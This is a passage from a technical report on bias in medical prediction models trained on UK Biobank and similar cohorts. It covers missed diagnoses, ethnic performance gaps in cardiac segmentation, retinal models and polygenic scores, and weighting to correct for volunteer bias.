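Leaving out deprivation, sex and ethnicity made predictions worse for the most deprived fifth. People in that fifth have more kidney disease than expected from the other predictors, so the blind model underestimated their risk even more than the naive model did. All three models had an AUC of 0.744 in that fifth.

The imputed model's excellent result is much less informative than it looks, because the "cases" in the table include those the hidden Markov model added. The researchers therefore tested the imputed model against the same kind of outcome it was trained on. It would probably have scored close to 100 even if the added cases were wrong.

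Simulations are better evidence because the researchers knew the true answer. In the under-tested group, 134 cases occurred for every 100 the naive model predicted, and 101 for every 100 the imputed model predicted. When the simulated tests missed some cases, the imputed model's figure rose to 120, still better than the naive model's 133.

The method can't reliably distinguish infrequent testing from fast-progressing disease, since both lead to late diagnosis. It assumes that kidney disease progresses at the same speed in everyone. When the researchers made it progress faster in the simulated under-tested group, the imputed model predicted too many cases there, with 90 occurring for every 100 predicted. If kidney disease progresses faster in poor people, the method could also predict too many cases among them.

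### Blood from everyone

UK Biobank offers a more direct way to find missed cases, because staff took blood from participants whether or not a doctor thought they needed a test. Jeong and colleagues used these samples to measure recognition delay, the time between an abnormal result and the first diagnosis code or relevant prescription. They studied 186,449 participants whose general practice records covered at least the year before they joined.

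| | Results in the disease range | No earlier record of the condition | Of those, recorded within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 6,663 | 19% | 81% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 1,967 | 32% | 55% |
| Anaemia | 7,600 | 62% | 31% |

One abnormal result does not establish a diagnosis. A doctor may reasonably decide that a borderline value needs no action, and some results return to normal. Of 452 participants whose haemoglobin had been low and who still had no record of anaemia at a repeat visit in 2012–13, only 26% still had low haemoglobin. But mild cases don't explain every missing record, because among people without a record whose haemoglobin was at least 2 grams per decilitre below the threshold, only 54% had anaemia recorded within five years.

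Even participants who saw a doctor often had no diagnosis recorded. Among participants in England and Wales with no record of kidney disease, 97% later had another kidney test at their general practice. After a first abnormal result there, only 37% had a diagnosis recorded within a year, compared with 81% for diabetes.

Missing general practice records made the delays look even longer. Across all of UK Biobank, including people without linked records, 52% of unrecorded diabetes appeared in the data within five years, compared with 81% among people with linked records. A model trained on the whole cohort would treat many of the remaining people as free of diabetes, although their doctors may have diagnosed it long ago.

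Deprived participants did not generally wait longer for a diagnosis. Among initially unrecorded cases of anaemia, 36% in the most deprived Townsend fifth were recorded within five years, compared with 25% in the least deprived. The figures were 44% for participants who were not White and 30% for White participants. Differences in severity did not explain either gap. For kidney disease and diabetes, the five-year figures were too uncertain to establish differences by deprivation or ethnicity, although an adjusted analysis suggested that diabetes was recorded sooner in deprived participants.

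The data do not show why. Deprived people often have other illnesses, which may bring them to a doctor who then notices the anaemia. Volunteers may also be more willing to see a doctor than neighbours who did not join. Developers should therefore not assume that doctors miss more disease in deprived groups, or that the pattern among volunteers holds for everyone else.

### Training on the test result

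Jeong and colleagues also compared models trained on earlier recorded diagnoses with models trained on blood results. The models were meant to help choose which people without a diagnosis to test, and all of them used the same information from before the blood test. With the researchers' main type of model, the 10% of people with the highest scores included 26% fewer cases of diabetes, 23% fewer of kidney disease and 29% fewer of anaemia when the model was trained on diagnoses than when it was trained on blood results.

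This table shows the share of unrecorded cases that each version found in different groups:

| | Trained on diagnoses | Trained on blood results |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, least deprived fifth | 12% | 20% |
| Diabetes, most deprived fifth | 25% | 38% |
| Diabetes, White | 18% | 18% |
| Diabetes, not White | 32% | 89% |
| Anaemia, least deprived fifth | 19% | 28% |
| Anaemia, most deprived fifth | 27% | 35% |

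The model trained on blood results detected many more cases of diabetes among people who were not White, but it also selected 74% of them for testing, compared with 26% for the other model. Only about 3% of those it selected had a result in the diabetes range. Some of these results may be misleading, because HbA1c can be higher in South Asian and Black people than in White people with the same blood sugar.

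Testing the models against later diagnoses could lead a developer to choose the wrong one. For anaemia, the model trained on blood results had an AUC of 0.71 for low haemoglobin, compared with 0.63 for a model trained on diagnoses in the next five years. When the researchers tested the same models against later diagnoses, the model trained on blood results had an AUC of 0.63 and the one trained on diagnoses had 0.70. For diabetes, which doctors usually record quickly, later diagnoses were a reasonable substitute for the blood result.

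Some apparent forecasts are really late diagnoses of disease that was already present. Among participants whose diabetes was first recorded within a year of joining, 48% already had a test result in the diabetes range when they joined, as did 29% of those first recorded in the second year. Delphi-2M's developers left a one-year gap between each prediction and the diagnoses used to test it, which should remove many of these cases but not all.

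If developers know how often each group's cases go unrecorded, they can correct a model trained on diagnoses. Let g be the chance that a person has a diagnosis, and c the chance that a person with the disease has one. The chance that someone without a diagnosis has the disease is:

g × (1 − c) / (c × (1 − g))

In the example of the two equally ill groups, 10% of each group has the disease. In group A, 80% of ill people are diagnosed (c), so 8% of the group has a recorded diagnosis (g), and someone without a diagnosis has a 2.2% chance of being ill. In group B, c is 50% and g is 5%, so the chance is 5.3%. A model trained on diagnoses would rank group A as higher risk, although undiagnosed disease is more than twice as common in group B.

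Health records alone are not enough to estimate c. Jeong and colleagues could estimate it because they had everyone's blood results. With this correction, a simple anaemia model found 74 cases per 1,000 tests instead of 57, about as many as a model trained directly on the blood results. The correction also helped with kidney disease and diabetes, though training directly on blood results still worked better for diabetes.

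A health service could instead test a random sample of its patients. When the researchers trained simple models on the blood results of a tenth of the training group, the anaemia model found 66 cases per 1,000 tests, achieving about half the possible gain. The kidney model did not improve, probably because the sample contained only about 50 unrecorded cases. Rare conditions would need much larger samples, and diseases such as dementia and depression have no equally simple blood test to replace the recorded diagnosis.

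## Ethnic minorities in models built on scans, proteins and genomes

A heart risk score with ten predictors can work well for people who hardly appear in its training data, because it has only about ten coefficients and each applies to everybody. If a 20-point rise in blood pressure multiplies the risk of a heart attack by about the same amount in Bangladeshi and White patients, data from White volunteers can provide most of the information needed to predict risk in both groups. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. Bangladeshi patients may still have a higher risk overall, but adjusting for that takes only one extra coefficient, and about 100 cases of heart disease among them would be enough to estimate it to within roughly 20%.

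A neural network that analyses scans has millions of parameters and learns for itself which features of an image to use. A blood pressure of 150 means much the same in anyone, but the pattern of light and dark at the edge of the heart may differ in people with more fat under the skin or those scanned on another machine. Genetic scores have a similar weakness, because many of the variants they use don't cause disease themselves but lie near variants that do.

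### Too little data, or a different relation

A model can perform badly for a minority because it was trained on too few examples from that group, or because the same measurement means something different in that group. Suppose a protein level of 10 units goes with a 10% risk of disease in group A and a 5% risk in group B. A model trained on 9,500 people from A and 500 from B, using only the protein level, will predict a risk of about 9.75% for anyone with that level. Recruiting more people from B until the groups were equal would change the prediction to 7.5%, which is too low for A and too high for B.

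The model needs another input, ideally whatever causes the difference, such as kidney function. Even with that input, 500 people from B may be too few to learn from, and recruiting more would then help.

Developers can test whether a model has too little data on an ethnic minority group by adding people from that group to the training data in steps. If the model's error for the group keeps falling, it had too few examples. If the error levels off well above the majority group's, the model may lack an input, or the outcome may be harder to predict in the minority group.

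### Tracing hearts

Doctors measure how well a heart pumps by tracing the outlines of its chambers on an MRI scan. This is slow, so researchers train networks to do it, a task called segmentation. They usually grade the result with the Dice score, which compares the model's outline with an expert's:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (model's area + expert's area)

If the expert marks 100 pixels, the model marks 90, and 85 are in both, the score is 170 / 190, or 89%.

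Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Cardiac MR Image Analysis*, were the first to test such a network for differences between ethnic groups, using scans from 5,903 UK Biobank participants. They followed it with a more detailed study of healthy participants, *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues, 2022), which gave these results:

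| | Participants used in development | Average Dice in the test group |
|---|---|---|
| White | 3,570 | 92.4% |
| Asian | 313 | 88.3% |
| Black | 190 | 86.0% |
| Other | 144 | 86.0% |
| Mixed | 136 | 84.5% |
| Chinese | 87 | 83.8% |

The ethnic groups rank in the same order by score as by number of participants. Men and women took part in about equal numbers and had almost identical scores. Age, body size, blood pressure and diabetes did not explain the differences in scores between ethnic groups.

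A difference of a few Dice points can matter to a patient because doctors classify heart failure partly by ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. One dividing line is 50%. In a further test on 150 participants with heart muscle disease, the automatic tracings put 8 of the 107 White participants and 10 of the 43 other participants on the wrong side of that line. The second group is small, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

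In the 2021 study, Puyol-Antón and colleagues had also tried several remedies:

| | White | Black | Average of six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.5% | 85.9% | 87.7% |
| Equal numbers from each group in every training batch | 90.9% | 93.1% | 93.2% |
| Network also learns to identify ethnicity | 92.8% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Separate final model for each group | 91.1% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
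| Small training set with equal groups | 79.3% | 79.8% | 80.3% |

The small balanced set had 87 people from each group, the number available in the smallest group. It produced nearly equal scores by making the model worse for everyone, including Chinese participants, whose number was about the same as before. They had evidently been benefiting from the heart images of thousands of White participants, so even an image model applies some of what it learns from one group to others.

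Training on equal batches worked much better because it kept all the data and used the minority scans more often. The score for White participants fell by two to three points, which most health services would probably accept given how much everyone else gained.

### Fifteen Black participants

In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of the gap. They took scans from 218 Black and 218 White participants, matched on age and sex, and trained a network to predict which group a scan came from. It was right 96% of the time, and 91% with the heart blurred out, but only 55% with the picture cropped to the heart, which is little better than guessing. Most of the difference between the groups' scans therefore lay outside the heart, for example in the fat under the skin and in artefacts from the scanner.

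Lee and colleagues could also recover ethnicity about 95% of the time from the segmentation networks' internal summaries of each scan. The rate was similar whether they had trained the network on White participants only, Black participants only or equal numbers of each, so this information about ethnicity cannot fully explain the gap. Training the networks on cropped scans narrowed the gap but did not close it.

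A second paper put the remedies through a harsher test. Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, deliberately trained on 4,221 White participants and only 15 Black ones. They then tested the models on 469 White and 223 Black participants (Dice runs from 0 to 1 in this table):

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.896 | 0.846 |
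| Black participants' scans repeated | 0.894 | 0.891 |
| Errors on Black participants' scans count for more | 0.891 | 0.831 |
| Scans cropped to the heart | 0.959 | 0.937 |
| Cropped and repeated | 0.958 | 0.941 |

Training the network repeatedly on scans from the same 15 people nearly closed the gap. Repetition adds no information, so those scans must already have contained most of what the network needed, and ordinary training had made too little use of them. Giving more weight to errors on the same scans made the results worse, although it should have had a similar effect. The cropping in the table uses one network to find the heart and a second to trace it, so a hospital could crop new patients' scans in the same way.

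Lee and colleagues also tested the models on 84 patients at St Thomas' Hospital in London, 54 of them Black. The ordinary model scored 0.886 for White patients and 0.879 for Black patients, and chance could explain the difference. A gap as large as the one in UK Biobank would probably have shown up even in this small group. The hospital test used only images of the heart at its fullest, so the two tests differ, but it is still surprising that the gap almost vanished without any remedy.

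Part of the gap may come from the experts' tracings. According to the 2022 paper by Puyol-Antón and colleagues, two laboratories had traced most of the scans, and two cardiologists at Guy's and St Thomas' later traced the other 685. People who are not White make up about 19% of the full set of scans but only about 5% of UK Biobank, so the later batch may have been chosen largely to add them. If the cardiologists drew slightly different outlines, a network trained mostly on the laboratories' tracings would score lower on scans of people from ethnic minorities, and repeating a few of the cardiologists' scans during training could teach it their style.

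This is a conjecture, and there is evidence against it. The 2021 paper describes ten experts who each traced a random mixture of participants, and the gap remained when the 2022 analysis adjusted for where the tracing was done, though that adjustment would be weak if location and ethnicity were closely correlated. If one team retraced a mixed sample without knowing who had traced it before, that would settle the question.

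### Photographs of the retina

In retinal models, the largest performance gap is often not between ethnic groups. In *On Biases in a UK Biobank-based Retinal Image Classification Model*, Alloula, Mustafa and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect high blood pressure from photographs of the back of the eye, using data from 78,346 participants. Its AUC was 0.71 overall, but 0.55 in the worst age group and 0.64 at the worst assessment centre. Sensitivity also differed by at least 10 percentage points between ethnic groups.

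The result for assessment centres is odd, because UK Biobank used the same type of camera and the same procedures everywhere. Age, sex, image quality and the share of people with high blood pressure did not explain it. Alloula and colleagues tried eight remedies, including repeating scans from small groups in the training data, but none reliably improved the model's performance at the worst centre. Researchers could easily mistake a fault like this for an ethnic gap, since some centres recruited from much more diverse cities than others.

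Other retinal tests have found little or no ethnic gap. Nielsen, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of demographic bias in retinal age prediction machine learning models*, adapted RETFound, a network that other researchers had already trained on a very large collection of retinal images, to estimate the age of healthy UK Biobank participants. These are its average errors in years, from ordinary photographs, from optical coherence tomography (OCT, which images the layers of the retina) and from both:

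| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 3.41 | 3.24 | 3.34 |
| OCT | 4.37 | 4.10 | 4.45 |
| Both | 3.01 | 2.75 | 3.16 |

Only the OCT model showed a statistically significant difference between ethnic groups. The statistical test compared whether the model's age estimates were too high or too low, so it could find a difference even though the average errors look very similar. With only 115 Asian and 118 Black participants tested, a gap of less than half a year could easily go undetected.

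Training a model on a different population does not always do much harm. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* compared two networks, one trained on 904,170 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and the other on the same number from Shanghai. Both did well on images very different from those they were trained on, and ethnicity had little effect on fairness, though age had more. *Retinal biological age correlates with bone mineral density and fracture risk score* applied a model trained on 40,480 Korean participants to UK Biobank, the reverse of the direction in most such transfers.

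How well a retinal model works across ethnic groups probably depends on which disease it is used to detect. *Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective as a Retinal-Specific Foundation* (2025) found that RETFound detected diseases elsewhere in the body better than older networks did, but still had trouble generalising to other ethnic groups. These diseases leave fainter signs on the retina than eye disease, which often leaves a visible mark, so a network may rely more on features that happen to accompany the disease in its training data. *Clinical Positioning and Implementation of a Deep-Learning Retinal Biomarker (Reti-CVD)* reviews a retinal score for heart disease that has been tested mostly in East Asian and European-ancestry cohorts, and advises against using it in other groups until researchers have checked it there.

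### Blood proteins

Protein models may use hundreds or thousands of inputs, many more than a short risk score, but unlike the inputs to an image network, each one is a named substance that exists in everyone.

*Proteomic aging clock predicts mortality and risk of common age-related diseases in diverse populations* (Argentieri et al., 2024) describes a model, built with UK Biobank data, that estimates age from 204 blood proteins. The correlation between estimated and actual age was 0.94 in UK Biobank, 0.92 among 3,977 people in the China Kadoorie Biobank and 0.94 among 1,990 people in FinnGen.

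This is encouraging, but the correlation would still be 0.92 if the model overestimated every Chinese participant's age by ten years. Predicting age is also easier than predicting who will fall ill. And people in China differ from Chinese people in Britain in diet and medical care, among other things, so a model that works in one group may not work in the other.

The laboratory test can also introduce errors. Many protein tests use a molecule that binds to the protein, and a gene variant that changes the protein's shape can weaken that binding. If the variant is common in one population, the test will underestimate how much of the protein many of its members have.

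### How a polygenic score works

A polygenic score estimates a person's genetic tendency towards a disease or a trait such as height. Researchers first test millions of variants, one at a time, for a link with the trait, and give each a weight, β. A person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant, x, and the score is the weighted sum:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

For example, if three variants have weights of 0.10, 0.05 and −0.08, someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third scores 0.25. Real scores may use from a few dozen variants to more than a million.

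A polygenic score can lose accuracy in another population even if every causal variant has the same effect in everyone, partly because the variants' frequencies differ. A variant's contribution to the differences between people is 2p(1 − p)β², where p is its frequency and β is its effect size. With a β of 0.1, a variant carried on 40% of chromosomes contributes 0.0048, but one carried on 5% contributes 0.00095, about a fifth as much. Variants that are rare in Europe but common elsewhere may be missing from the score.

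Linkage is the other reason. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a harmless variant can predict disease because it is usually inherited with a harmful one nearby. If the correlation between the two is 0.9 in the training sample, the harmless variant explains 81% (0.9²) as much as the harmful one would. In a population where the correlation is 0.5, it explains 25% as much.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, estimated that differences in variant frequency and linkage explain 70% to 80% of the accuracy that polygenic scores based on European data lose in people of African ancestry, for traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes. The rest could come from variants whose effects differ between populations, for instance because a variant that increases appetite affects weight more where food is plentiful.

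### What the scores lose

About 86% of participants in genome-wide studies are of European descent, according to *Optimal strategies for learning multi-ancestry polygenic scores vary across traits*, so most polygenic scores are built mainly on data from this group. In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained scores for 84 traits on 371,018 White British participants in UK Biobank and applied them to 36,778 patients in Los Angeles. Accuracy fell steadily with genetic distance, a measure of how much a person's DNA differs from that of the training sample.

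Accuracy fell with genetic distance from the training sample even within groups that researchers usually treat as uniform. Among patients of European ancestry, predictions were 14% less accurate for the furthest tenth than for the closest tenth, and about as accurate as for the closest tenth of Hispanic patients. Ding and colleagues calculated these accuracies from a formula that assumes each variant has the same effect in everyone, so the true losses could be larger.

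The scores themselves also changed with genetic distance from the training sample for 82 of the 84 traits. For 30 of those, the score and the trait changed in opposite directions, so people further from the training sample might have higher scores but lower values of the trait. A doctor who used such a score to compare patients of different ancestry could rank them in the wrong order, even if the score worked well within each group.

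Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained polygenic scores for 15 traits on 336,923 UK Biobank participants and tested them on 69,500 others. In *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, they report that genetic distance explained only about 0.5% of the variation in individual prediction errors for height.

The two results are compatible. Genetic distance is a good guide to how well a score works in a group but a very poor guide to how wrong it will be for one patient, because most of the error in any one person's prediction has nothing to do with ancestry. For example, a score that explains 20% of the variation in a trait in a nearby group and 5% in a distant group of the same size has lost three quarters of its accuracy. But if the errors follow a bell curve, knowing a person's group would explain only about 0.4% of the variation in their squared errors.

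The pattern also depends on the trait. For several types of white blood cell, accuracy dropped almost to zero even a short distance from the training sample, perhaps because infections have put different pressures on immune genes in different places. For type 2 diabetes, the share of cases the model found rose with distance, while the share of flagged people who had the disease stayed about the same.

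Building polygenic scores on more varied samples helps more for some traits than for others. *Clinical utility of polygenic scores for cardiometabolic disease in Arabs* found that European-derived scores did 27% worse in 420 UK Biobank participants whose DNA resembled that of people in Saudi Arabia than in participants of European ancestry. Scores optimised for Arabs did better for blood pressure and triglycerides, a type of blood fat, but not clearly for other traits.

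The problem also appears in American data. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* used the All of Us cohort to test scores for taking up smoking, each built on a different ancestry group. All the scores became less accurate with distance from their training sample, though the decline was much less regular for the score built on African ancestry.

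Larger DNA models also have this problem. Farooq, Atito and colleagues (2026) warn in *Transformer models in genomics* that models trained on DNA sequences pass their biases on to the population studies that later use them.

### Ethnicity, ancestry and deprivation

Self-reported ethnicity is the category people choose on a form, and it reflects family, culture and the options listed. Genetic ancestry describes how closely a person's DNA resembles that of reference groups, and area deprivation describes the area where the person lives. The three are correlated, so a gap in one often appears in the others, but none can replace another.

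UK Biobank's form had no "Arab" option. Of the 420 participants with DNA similar to that of Saudi Arabians, 365 described themselves as "other ethnic group" or as having another White or Asian background. An audit by ethnic category would split them up and count them with people of quite different ancestry.

Genetic categories leave people out too. *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* used a program to assign UK Biobank participants to continental groups and dropped anyone for whom no group had a probability above 50%. This rule is most likely to exclude people of mixed ancestry, so nobody knows how well a score works for them. A continuous measure of genetic distance avoids the problem.

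Models that read retinal photographs may perform differently across ethnic groups because retinas differ in colour. Rajesh, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging*, measured how darkly pigmented the retina was in 44,320 UK Biobank participants. Black and Chinese participants had much darker retinas on average than White participants, but the groups overlapped widely. If pigment causes a model's errors, breaking down its results by pigment would reveal errors among both White and Black patients that averages for each ethnic group could hide.

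The accuracy of a genetic score can depend on deprivation as much as on ancestry. In the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, errors rose with the Townsend index for 11 of the 15 traits. For most traits, the index explained more of the variation in individual errors than genetic distance did, though both explained very little, for the reason given above. If weight varies more in poor areas, any prediction of it will have larger errors there, so larger errors do not necessarily mean that genes matter less.

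A developer who finds an ethnic gap in a model's performance should therefore ask what could cause it. More varied DNA samples may improve a polygenic score, but they won't recover a diagnosis that doctors missed because a patient had no interpreter. Repeating the analysis among people with similar levels of deprivation can help separate the explanations.

### A cohort for one group

Genes & Health recruits British Bangladeshi and Pakistani volunteers, and its data come largely from East London. UK Biobank has only a few hundred Bangladeshi participants, whereas Genes & Health researchers have followed 23,554 people through their health records for a median of 10.2 years. In that time, 1,522 of them had a major cardiovascular or kidney event, which is easily enough events to test whether a heart risk model ranks these volunteers well by risk and predicts the right level of risk.

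Participants' median age at the start was 31, nine years below UK Biobank's minimum. South Asian people in Britain tend to develop diabetes and heart disease earlier than White people do, so a cohort that starts at age 40 misses the earliest cases.

Bangladeshi participants in the cohort were more likely than Pakistani participants to develop a combination of mental illness, such as depression, and physical conditions, such as diabetes or high blood pressure. People in more deprived areas were also more likely to develop this combination. A model trained on data that recorded both ethnic groups as "Asian" could not learn the difference between them, and one trained without data on deprivation could miss the link with deprivation.

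The East London cohort does not represent Bangladeshi and Pakistani communities in Bradford or Birmingham, and its volunteers may not be typical even of East London. Researchers who compare its results with UK Biobank's must also allow for differences in age, place and deprivation before they attribute any difference to ancestry. Researchers who used the cohort to calculate a genetic score for the combination of mental and physical illness still had to take most of the score's weights from studies of people with European ancestry.

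## Reweighting the sample and bounding the error

Developers who can't recruit a new cohort can try to correct the one they have. The usual method is inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to participants from groups that were less likely to take part. If few tenants joined, for example, each one who did represents several who didn't.

### One tenant for eleven home owners

Suppose 900 homeowners and 100 tenants join a cohort, but only 45% of the target population are homeowners. The developers pool the participants with a representative sample of that population, such as the census records of 1,000 people. They then estimate P, the chance that someone in the pool with given characteristics is a participant, and give each participant a weight of (1 − P) / P.

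| | Owners | Tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 900 | 100 |
| Representative sample | 450 | 550 |
| P | 900 / 1,350 = 66.7% | 100 / 650 = 15.4% |
| Weight | 0.5 | 5.5 |

After weighting, the 900 owners count as 450 people and the 100 tenants as 550, matching their shares of the population. (If the developers had a list of everyone invited, including those who refused, P would be the participation rate and the weight would be 1 / P.) Finally, the developers refit the model with these weights, so that an error on one tenant counts as much as the same error on eleven owners.

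Real cohorts differ from the population in many ways at once, so developers usually estimate P with a regression on age, education, health and any other variables both datasets record.

Suppose 5% of the owners and 12% of the tenants in the cohort develop a disease. A model that ignores home ownership would put the average risk at 5.7% without weights and 8.9% with them. The weighted figure is right for the population if the tenants who joined are typical of those who didn't. A model that includes home ownership could learn the 5% and the 12% with or without weights. In training, weights matter most when a model leaves out something that affected who joined. They matter more broadly in testing, because a sensitivity or an average predicted risk depends on the mix of people in the test group.

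Weighting makes estimates less precise. The effective sample size is the number of people in a representative sample that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.5² + 100 × 5.5²) = 1,000,000 / 3,250 ≈ 308

The weighted risk is 8.9%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 12%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 100 tenants, so recruiting another 9,000 owners would hardly narrow the interval.

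Software that treats a weight of 5.5 as five and a half real people could report too narrow a confidence interval, so *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* calls for standard errors that account for the weights. Researchers also often cap the largest weights, which makes the results more stable but leaves the rarest kinds of participant underweighted.

### Weights from the census

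Van Alten and colleagues built their weights for UK Biobank from the census sample they had matched to the cohort's ages and catchment areas. The two datasets shared ten usable characteristics: year of birth, sex, ethnicity, education, employment, region, housing tenure, number of cars, self-reported health and whether the person lived alone. The researchers divided these into categories and combined the categories in pairs, which gave 4,820 candidate predictors of taking part. They fitted these using LASSO regression, which drops predictors that add little.

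After weighting, the share of the cohort reporting poor health rose from 4.4% to 8.5%, close to the census figure of 9.3%. The share of home owners fell from 89.9% to 75.3%, compared with 73.6% in the census. The weights also reduced the bias in the associations that van Alten and colleagues had compared with the census, by an average of 87% for associations between yes-or-no characteristics and 78% for those between characteristics with more than two values.

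These figures overstate how well the weights work, because the researchers designed the weights to match the same characteristics, in pairs, to the census. When they rebuilt the weights without the two variables in each comparison, the reduction fell to about 69%. That figure is a better guide to what weighting might do for an outcome such as dementia, which the census doesn't record. It may still be too optimistic, because some of the remaining variables are good substitutes for the ones removed. For example, the number of cars someone has is a fair predictor of home ownership.

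Van Alten and colleagues also checked variables that were not in the census sample. Weighting raised the average Townsend score from −1.317 to −0.414, much closer to the national average of 0. But the mostly urban population that UK Biobank invited was probably more deprived than average. If so, the weighted cohort is still noticeably too affluent.

These weights also raised the mortality ratio for physical inactivity from 1.34 to 2.03. The published p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.1 to 1.7 before weighting and 1.5 to 2.7 after, so the weighted estimate is less certain.

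Across the regressions that van Alten and colleagues examined, weighting reduced the effective sample size to an average of 156,698, or 32% of the original, with a range of 24% to 41%. The formula above, which uses only the weights, gives 40.8%. If dementia cases lost information at the average rate, the 11,380 in UK Biobank would provide as much information as about 3,600 unweighted cases. That is still a large number, but a model builder studying a rarer disease or one ethnic group could easily have too few cases.

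Selective volunteering often weakens associations, as it seems to have done for inactivity. Weighting may therefore increase the estimate enough that the association is no harder to detect, even with a wider interval.

### Why other weights gave different answers

Stamatakis and colleagues weighted UK Biobank to match the Health Survey for England and found that most links between lifestyle and death changed little. The hazard ratio for death comparing people with the least healthy habits to those with the healthiest was only 9% higher after weighting.

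Alcohol was an exception. Before weighting, people who drank at least five times a week died of cardiovascular disease at 0.63 times the rate of people who never drank. After weighting, the ratio was 0.99. Its 95% interval (0.65 to 1.50) is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm, but other evidence also casts doubt on the benefit. In a 2021 article for the Institute of Alcohol Studies, the same research team reports that moderate drinkers in ten representative UK cohorts had 1.03 times the cardiovascular death rate of people who had never drunk, compared with 0.73 times in unweighted UK Biobank data. A model trained on the unweighted data could therefore lower a patient's predicted risk because they drink.

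Van Alten and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets of weights mainly to the reference data. The census had a response rate of almost 100%, compared with 68% for the surveys, and its sample was about 100 times as large as Stamatakis and colleagues' sample of 6,666. It also recorded where people lived in enough detail to exclude people UK Biobank never invited, and region was one of the strongest predictors of taking part.

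These are real advantages, but much of the apparent disagreement between the two teams comes from their choice of outcome. In their census comparisons, van Alten and colleagues looked at associations between characteristics recorded at about the same time, such as poor health and paid work, both of which affected who volunteered. Stamatakis and colleagues studied deaths in the years after people joined. When van Alten and colleagues also looked at later deaths, they too found mostly small changes, except for inactivity.

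Other work on deaths supports the more reassuring view. *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank* found that the unweighted cohort agreed closely with 18 British survey-based studies on well-established risk factors. The Sax Institute's *Reliability of 45 and Up Study supported by new research* reports that weighting the Australian cohort to match the population on seven characteristics, including education and marital status, made little difference to associations with mortality. These results are less reassuring about the many weak predictors in a machine-learning model than about familiar risk factors.

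Genetic studies give a sense of how much the choice of weights matters. Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023), in *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, weighted UK Biobank participants to match 21,816 respondents to the Health Survey for England on 14 characteristics. The survey is smaller and less representative than the census, but it records income, smoking, drinking and body measurements, which the census does not. The weights averaged 1 and ranged from 0.02 to 50.01, so the participant with the largest weight counted about 2,500 times as much as the one with the smallest. Weighting reduced the effective sample size to about 36% of the original.

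One check on the weights used gene variants outside the sex chromosomes. Such variants cannot determine whether someone is male or female, so any link between them and sex must come from something else, such as men and women volunteering for different reasons. In the raw data, these variants appeared to explain 2.1% of the variation in sex. Weighting reduced this to 1.2%, which suggests that it removed only some of the bias.

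Schoeler and colleagues then estimated how strongly gene variants relate to 19 traits, with and without weights. After weighting, the effect was at least a fifth smaller for 25% of the 1,690 variants clearly linked to a trait, and at least a fifth larger for 17%. Effects did not change direction. Results for cholesterol and blood pressure changed less than those for education, diet and smoking, which are more closely related to volunteering. The correlation between the genetic influences on insomnia and on risk-taking changed the most, from 0.02 to 0.31, but only 5 of the 153 correlations changed by more than chance could explain.

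The census weights mostly increased the estimated effects of genetic variants. In *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes*, Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of known variants grew by an average of 10.9% for years of education, 9.1% for body mass index and 2.1% for height, but shrank by 16% for breast cancer.

The choice of variants may explain part of this. Schoeler and colleagues looked at variants that had passed a strict significance test in UK Biobank. Such variants often pass partly by luck, so their effects tend to shrink when re-estimated. Van Alten and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing variants from studies that did not include UK Biobank. Their weights also seem to capture more of what makes people volunteer, since genes explained 4.8% of the variation in them, compared with 0.9% for the survey-based weights.

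The census weights look like the better default for most purposes. But a developer whose results depend on smoking or income would have reason to try both sets, and to worry if the two gave different results.

### What weighting cannot repair

Weights correct only for differences recorded in both the cohort and the reference dataset. Two women of the same age, education, health and housing can still differ in how much they worry about their health or trust researchers. If the one who is more careful about her health is more likely to volunteer, the weighted cohort will still be healthier than the population it is meant to represent.

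Schoeler and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that weighted genetic results would be more biased than unweighted ones. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)*, however, warns that when unmeasured factors drive participation, weighting still changes the results, which may give a false sense that the bias has gone.

Weighting can increase the error in a predicted risk. Suppose the tenants in the earlier example have a true risk of 12%, but those who volunteered are unusually healthy and have a risk of only 4%. The owners who volunteered are typical of owners, with a risk of 5%. The true population average is 8.9%. The raw cohort gives 4.9%, and the weighted cohort gives 4.5% because it counts the healthy tenants more heavily.

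Neither set of weights uses people's DNA. *Participation bias in the estimation of heritability and genetic correlation* points out that, for genetic research, such weights are sufficient only if genes affect participation entirely through the characteristics in the weighting model, such as education or drinking.

The Heckman correction, a method from economics, can allow for some unmeasured causes. It models participation and the outcome together and estimates how strongly the unmeasured influences on the two are correlated. The review describes one application to a genetic study of reasoning scores from a UK Biobank follow-up. After the correction, only 3 of the 11 genome regions clearly linked to the scores remained, and the effects were 15% smaller on average.

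But the method needs at least one variable that affects whether people take part and has no direct effect on the outcome. Distance from an assessment centre may not qualify, because people who live far from a city may differ in health for other reasons. The standard version also assumes that the hidden influences follow a bell curve, and it suits a continuous score better than a yes-or-no diagnosis.

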